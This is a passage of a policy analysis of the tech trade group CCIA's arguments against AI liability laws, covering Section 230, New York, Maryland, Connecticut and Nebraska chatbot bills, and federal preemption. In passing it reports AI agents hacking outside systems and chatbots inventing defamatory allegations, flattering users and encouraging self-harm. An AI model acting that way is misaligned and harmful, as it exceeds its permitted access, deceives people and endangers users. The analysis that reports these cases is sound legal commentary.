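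A narrower definition could fix the problem by excluding tools that only complete or correct a user's words. It would be better to limit the exception to cases where the AI supplied whatever made the content unlawful, a limit the coalition criticized the bill for lacking. But this would come close to the material contribution test. It would give AI companies and plaintiffs more certainty but change the law much less than the sponsors seem to have wanted.

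Schruers also said that "even the possibility" that someone had used generative AI to produce content could bring costly lawsuits. The bill's wording doesn't support this, since the conduct must actually involve AI. The argument is about procedure, and the coalition made it more carefully, saying that a plaintiff who plausibly alleged that the forum's AI had helped with a post could survive a motion to dismiss. The coalition added that a platform cannot reliably tell whether a post came from its own tool, because users may save AI text and paste it in later.

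A platform could keep records of what its tools produce, which would help identify exact copies but not text that a user had reworked. A narrower definition would reduce these disputes but not end them. Limiting the exception to harmful contributions might even add a factual question, because the parties would have to establish which words the AI wrote. CCIA did not estimate how many such suits to expect.

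### Moderation and the users who keep their protection

CCIA's best objection is about moderation, though Schruers put it mildly. He said the bill could make it harder to protect users from fraud and dangerous content, because many services rely partly on automated tools to enforce their rules. He did not mention that the bill leaves subsection (c)(2)(A) in place.

The *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* does address that provision. Its signatories argue that courts dismiss most suits over moderation under (c)(1), which has no good-faith requirement. A service left with only (c)(2)(A) would have to show good faith, a factual question that is harder to settle before the parties exchange evidence. The signatories also ask how anyone could establish the good faith of an AI system. A court could instead look at the people who chose the system and wrote its instructions.

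Services that remove posts also have a First Amendment defense. *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, points to *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated the curation of social media feeds as protected expression. That 2024 decision came after CCIA's statement and makes suits over removed posts less threatening than they looked in 2023.

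The posts that a moderation tool misses are a bigger problem. Suppose the forum screens every new post with a language model, which flags nine libels but misses the one about the baker. The baker could argue that the forum's decision to carry the post involved its use of generative AI. If a court agreed, the forum would lose its (c)(1) protection because it had screened the post, while a forum that screened nothing would keep it. That would bring back the moderator's dilemma and cast doubt on *Ryan v. X Corp.*, which protected a platform's AI moderation.

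The danger does not extend to simple filters that give each post a spam score, because they generate no text and so fall outside the bill's definition of generative AI. But the coalition's example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had used to refine its content policies and which clearly generates text. Redefining generative AI would not help a service that moderates with such a model. Congress would have to exempt moderation or require that the AI contribute to the harm.

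Schruers's claim that the bill "could immunize bad actors" is the weakest of the five, though it rests on a real gap in the drafting. Subsection (c)(1) protects both providers and users, and the bill removes the protection only from providers. The coalition argued that a malicious user who manipulated ChatGPT into a libelous answer and reposted it would be immune, while OpenAI would face liability.

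But the bill would only leave in place whatever immunity this user already has for reposting. The user probably has none, because someone who manipulates a chatbot into a libel is responsible at least "in part" for creating it. A person who innocently passes on a chatbot's mistake has a better claim to protection, but is not a bad actor. Schruers was also wrong to say that the bill would subject services' users to lawsuits, since the text of the exception covers only claims against providers. Congress could treat users and providers alike by adding the words "or user".

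### "Like any other company"

Hawley replied for the sponsors on the Senate floor. He said the bill "just says that these huge companies can be liable like any other company", with no special protection from government, and lets parents go to court on the same terms as anybody else (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023).

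This is a good answer when the AI company wrote the harmful words. A newspaper is liable for what its staff write, and it is hard to see why a chatbot's developer should be treated more leniently.

Hawley's reply does not address the example of the forum with autocomplete. S. 1993 has no size threshold, so it is not limited to "huge companies". Other websites would keep their Section 230 protection for users' posts, so a forum that suggested the word "pies" would be treated worse than a competitor with a text box without autocomplete. Repealing all of Section 230 would remove this difference.

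### Bills since 2023

S. 1993 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no senator appears to have reintroduced it. Hawley and Blumenthal have since sponsored the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal Section 230 and so make a separate AI exception unnecessary. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of a broad AI law, released in March 2026, would also repeal Section 230 after two years, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Public Knowledge groups the current Congress's narrower reform bills into three categories (deepfakes, moderation of lawful content, and recommendation algorithms), none of which is a general exclusion for AI.

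Representatives Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Jake Auchincloss (D-Massachusetts) introduced the closest successor, the Deepfake Liability Act (H.R. 6334), in December 2025. The bill would make a platform's immunity depend on taking basic steps against cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes, including investigating credible complaints and removing intimate content that victims identify.

Accounts of the Deepfake Liability Act's AI clause differ. Deseret News (2025) reports that AI-generated content would not be "automatically covered" by Section 230, which might leave courts to decide case by case. The Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act*, a tracker page from the adult industry's trade association, describes an outright exemption, which would be closer to S. 1993. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Deepfake Liability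 Act* lists no action since. CCIA does not appear to have published a response to the bill.

Hawley has since moved on to a different kind of AI liability. In September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, he announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents at a Senate hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Section 230 would be a poor defense to such a claim. If an AI agent crashed a hospital's computers, the hospital would be suing over what the agent did, not over anything it published.

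## CCIA's case against new liability for AI developers

CCIA also has an argument about who should pay when an AI system causes harm, which applies to lawsuits where Section 230 is little help. CCIA first made it in *Understanding AI*, a June 2023 white paper that never mentions Section 230. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 1993 the same month.

CCIA divides responsibility among four parties: the developer that trains a model, the operator (or deployer) that applies it to a task, the compute provider that supplies the hardware, and the user. It starts from "principles of agency", the law on when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. Compute providers would generally not be liable. Developers could be liable for defects "inherent to the design", such as a credit model built to rank people of color as less creditworthy. Operators would not be liable for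 design flaws or for what users do, so if a user ordered defamatory content, only the user would be liable. CCIA says this puts liability on whoever is most capable of minimizing the harm.

If a rival dictates a lie about the baker to a chatbot, this rule works much as Section 230 does. But it doesn't settle what happens when the chatbot itself makes up the claim about spoiled meat. The user didn't ask for anything false, and the operator can blame the developer's design. The developer can reply that all language models sometimes make things up and that nobody designed this one to produce that falsehood, so the baker might have no one to sue.

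Agency law would help the baker, since a newspaper is liable for a reporter's careless libel even if it trained and supervised the reporter well. CCIA also says there should be "little to no difference" whether a person or an AI system performs an act. Together, these principles suggest that a company should be liable for its chatbot's fabrications even when the company was careful. CCIA does not draw that conclusion, and it now opposes bills that come close to imposing such liability.

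According to Campbell (2026) in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, Meta's AI hallucinated sexual harassment allegations against several New York lawmakers in 2024. One was State Senator Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee. CCIA sent that committee two sets of comments in early 2026.

### The RAISE Act and the car mechanic

The first, on January 15, criticized the RAISE Act, a New York law on the most powerful AI models that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed in December. CCIA said the law makes developers liable for what third parties do with their models. It argued that if a mechanic modified a car's engine and it exploded, the mechanic would be liable, not the engine maker. It added that the law stops developers from requiring users to take on liability as a condition of use.

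The law Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is much narrower than that. It covers "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Harm inflicted by another person counts against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. An engine maker with no reason to expect the mechanic's work would not meet those conditions. Only the attorney general can sue, and the developer may argue that someone else was responsible. The law has no clause on shifting liability to users, so CCIA may have been working from an earlier draft.

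CCIA was also commenting on a text that legislators had begun to replace a week earlier, when New York State Senate bill S 8828 was introduced. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new version lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It penalizes a large developer's own failures, such as not reporting a serious incident, making false statements about risk or ignoring its own safety framework.

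CCIA's case was stronger against the December text, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That risk could include misuse by others. The replacement text drops this ban.

### Private lawsuits over chatbots

On January 27 Gonzalez introduced S 9051, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The bill would have barred operators from giving minors chatbots that, among other things, claim to be human, encourage self-harm or put flattery ahead of the user's safety. It included a private right of action, which lets individuals, not only public authorities, sue. Anyone injured by a violation could seek damages, including punitive damages, from the developer or the operator. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would presume the chatbot had caused or contributed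 to the injury unless the company proved otherwise.

In its comments of February 25, CCIA argued that judges could rarely dismiss such claims early because terms like "flattery" are subjective, so companies would settle weak cases to avoid the cost of exchanging evidence. In a press release the same day, it warned that small companies "could be sued out of existence" but did not estimate how many. CCIA raises the same concern about legal costs over Section 230, and the concern is reasonable when a plaintiff can sue over flattery.

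The objection is less persuasive against the presumption about self-harm, which applies only once a plaintiff has shown that the chatbot encouraged it. Chat logs would often show whether it did. Proving why someone then acted on the encouragement is much harder, especially if that person has died, and the presumption addresses that difficulty.

CCIA also warned that the bill might cover customer service chatbots, but the bill exempted chatbots offered solely for customer service, along with systems that organizations use internally.

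CCIA asked New York to leave enforcement to the state and give companies time to correct violations before being sued. It seems to have won at least the first point. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing a later draft, still objects to private suits and punitive damages. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, on the version that passed in June, describes the attorney general bringing cases on behalf of harmed users. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, likewise mentions only suits by the attorney general. Hochul signed the bill on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1. CCIA also wanted the law to cover children under 13, but it covers everyone under 18.

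### Strict liability in Maryland

Maryland's HB 1250 would have gone further by imposing strict liability on chatbot providers. In its March 3 testimony, CCIA quoted the clause making them liable for harm "even if the chatbot provider exercised all reasonable care". Another clause would have made them liable even if they had not distributed the chatbot directly to the user.

Both clauses closely match the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill that EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Its premise is that chatbots are "products, not people", and that a company should be responsible for a harmful chatbot as it would be for a charger that starts a fire.

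CCIA replied that a chatbot differs from a physical product because its output depends on what users type, which varies endlessly. It said providers would be liable for conversations they "cannot reasonably control" and might stop serving Maryland.

The comparison with a charger helps CCIA more than the drafters seem to have intended. A charger's maker is normally liable only if the charger is defective. The model bill makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user through the use of its chatbot", with no mention of a defect. Someone who burned a hand while following a chatbot's sound recipe could at least argue that the provider was liable. Requiring a defect would fix much of this problem. The clause also would not cover the baker, who was not using the chatbot.

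On March 26 CCIA testified against a second Maryland bill, HB 952, which it said would treat chatbot outputs as defective products under strict liability. CCIA called it "unprecedented" to apply product liability rules designed for physical defects to generative software. This was an overstatement, because Judge Conway had already let product liability claims over defects in Character.AI's app proceed. But HB 952 would apparently have gone further and covered the output itself.

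The outcome of the two Maryland bills is unclear. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a CCIA press release from December 1 (Jones, 2026), mentions only unnamed states that "pursued" broad liability for users' actions or AI outputs.

### Predictions without data

In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad bill on online safety and AI. In its March 4 comments, which quote no liability clause, CCIA argued that the bill's duties were too vague to follow safely. For example, developers would have to make synthetic content "marked and detectable", but the bill defined neither word. CCIA predicted that companies facing vague duties and large penalties would limit features or withdraw services. It asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto in May, but he signed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One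 AI Rulebook* (2026).

CCIA gave no data for its predictions that companies would leave Maryland or withdraw services in Connecticut. It named no company that had left a state over a similar law and did not estimate compliance costs. For the cost of lawsuits under S 9051, it cited an article on content moderation that Trevor Wagener, now its chief economist, published in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

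The January comments to New York and the testimony in Maryland and Connecticut also claim, in a sentence identical except for the state's name, that broad AI rules would put the state at a competitive disadvantage. The sentence's footnote cites the 2023 white paper, which has no figures on the subject. The prediction may still be right, particularly for small companies that could not afford a large judgment.

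### Is a chatbot a product?

In the 2023 white paper, CCIA wrote that existing laws, including product liability, would address "the vast majority of concerns" behind calls to regulate AI. That position can be reconciled with its opposition to the Maryland bills. Under ordinary product liability law, a plaintiff has to prove a defect. In design cases, many states also ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which gives a careful company a defense. CCIA can accept those rules and still oppose a statute that holds companies liable no matter how careful they were. The white paper also called for laws that treat people and AI systems alike, which a special rule for chatbots would not do.

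This explains CCIA's objection to HB 1250 better than it explains the group's statement on HB 952. In the Connecticut comments, CCIA listed product liability among the laws that already govern AI. Three weeks later it told Maryland that product liability was made for physical defects and did not suit chatbots. Kyle Sepe, a CCIA state policy manager, signed the Connecticut comments and is quoted in the Maryland statement. If CCIA's second position is right, legislators cannot count on product liability to protect chatbot users.

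CCIA's rule for developers has become vaguer too. In 2023 it said that developers may be responsible for defects inherent in a design, though its only example was a deliberate defect. In its January and March 2026 letters to New York and Maryland, it says only that users should not be responsible for "intentionally created flaws". Few developers create harmful flaws on purpose. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager because its training rewarded agreeableness, the developer did not intend the flaw, but the teenager is not at fault either.

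EPIC wants legislatures to settle the question. In May its lawyer Kara Williams testified in favor of Illinois HB 5044, which is based on the liability section of the model bill. The bill declares that chatbots are products and allows strict liability for the harm they cause. EPIC says this would hold companies accountable and bring justice to people who have suffered severe harm. Declaring chatbots products would spare plaintiffs a long argument over whether software counts as one, and legislators could do that without also adopting strict liability.

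Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group Brad Carson heads, proposes a milder standard in *It's Time for Accountability*, published on November 30, 2026. The group asks Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers, who would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test their products for child safety and publish the results. It argues that voluntary safeguards are easy to abandon and that companies have a strong incentive to keep children engaged. It also points out that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, though its technology will probably survive under license. A bankrupt company may not be able to pay the people it harmed, which is a good reason to require testing before release.

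A duty of care would address CCIA's complaint about HB 1250, because a company that took reasonable precautions would not be liable. But CCIA has also criticized "broad duties of care" on its policy blog. That criticism is hard to reconcile with its reliance on existing law, since ordinary negligence law itself imposes a broad duty of care.

### Nebraska's LB 525

The Disruptive Competition Project's *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, an August 2026 post, makes this criticism and describes the kind of law CCIA would accept. Governor Jim Pillen signed LB 525 in April, and its chatbot provisions take effect on July 1, 2027. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), operators must tell minors that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content and claims to be human. They must also have a protocol for users who mention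 suicide or self-harm.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which creates no private right of action but doesn't abolish ordinary negligence or product liability claims. The state can recover actual damages on behalf of people harmed, and civil penalties of at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. That maximum is trivial for a company like Google.

The post praises LB 525 for its clarity and "realistic" requirements, but several of them resemble rules that CCIA opposed elsewhere:

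| Subject | CCIA's objection elsewhere | What LB 525 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Age | New York should cover only children under 13 | Covers minors under 18 |
| Emotional language | "Simulate companionship" is too subjective | Reasonable measures against statements that "simulate emotional dependence" |
| AI notices | Repeated or persistent notices annoy users and may backfire | A persistent notice, or one at the start and at least every three hours |

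LB 525 is milder in some respects, since it often requires only "reasonable measures" and its notices are less frequent than Connecticut's hourly ones. Still, the comparison suggests that CCIA cares more about who can sue and how much a company can lose than about precise wording.

LB 525 also exempts voice assistants on consumer devices and chatbot features in other software. Google, Amazon and Apple, all on CCIA's board, make such products. According to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots*, Google spoke in favor of the apparent forerunner of LB 525's chatbot provisions at a hearing where nobody opposed it. There may be good reasons for the exemptions, but McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have sought state chatbot rules that leave out some of their key products.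 In the same Nebraska session, CCIA opposed LB 1083, which would have required large chatbot providers to assess and disclose risks to children and the public.

One argument for leaving enforcement to attorneys general is that they can choose serious cases and have less reason than a private lawyer to bring a weak one for a settlement. They are also willing to sue large companies. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under existing consumer protection laws. But a family with a good claim under LB 525 has to persuade the attorney general to bring it.

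### One federal rulebook

CCIA would prefer that Congress set a single national standard and preempt state AI laws. It says in the December 1 press release that inconsistent definitions and duties raise costs for companies operating in several states. This is plausible, given that the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year.

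CCIA has estimated the benefits of preemption, but not the cost of complying with different state laws. In November 2025 Wagener estimated that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

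Congress has been moving away from overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers of the largest models. In November Trahan announced a revision that would let states keep laws that are more protective. Even the original clause did not cover liability for injuries, so it would probably have left a chatbot liability law like Maryland's HB 1250 in place.

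Preemption is also in tension with CCIA's advice to rely on existing law. Most product liability and negligence law is state law, so a federal statute that displaced it without replacing it would remove the remedies that CCIA tells state legislators already exist.
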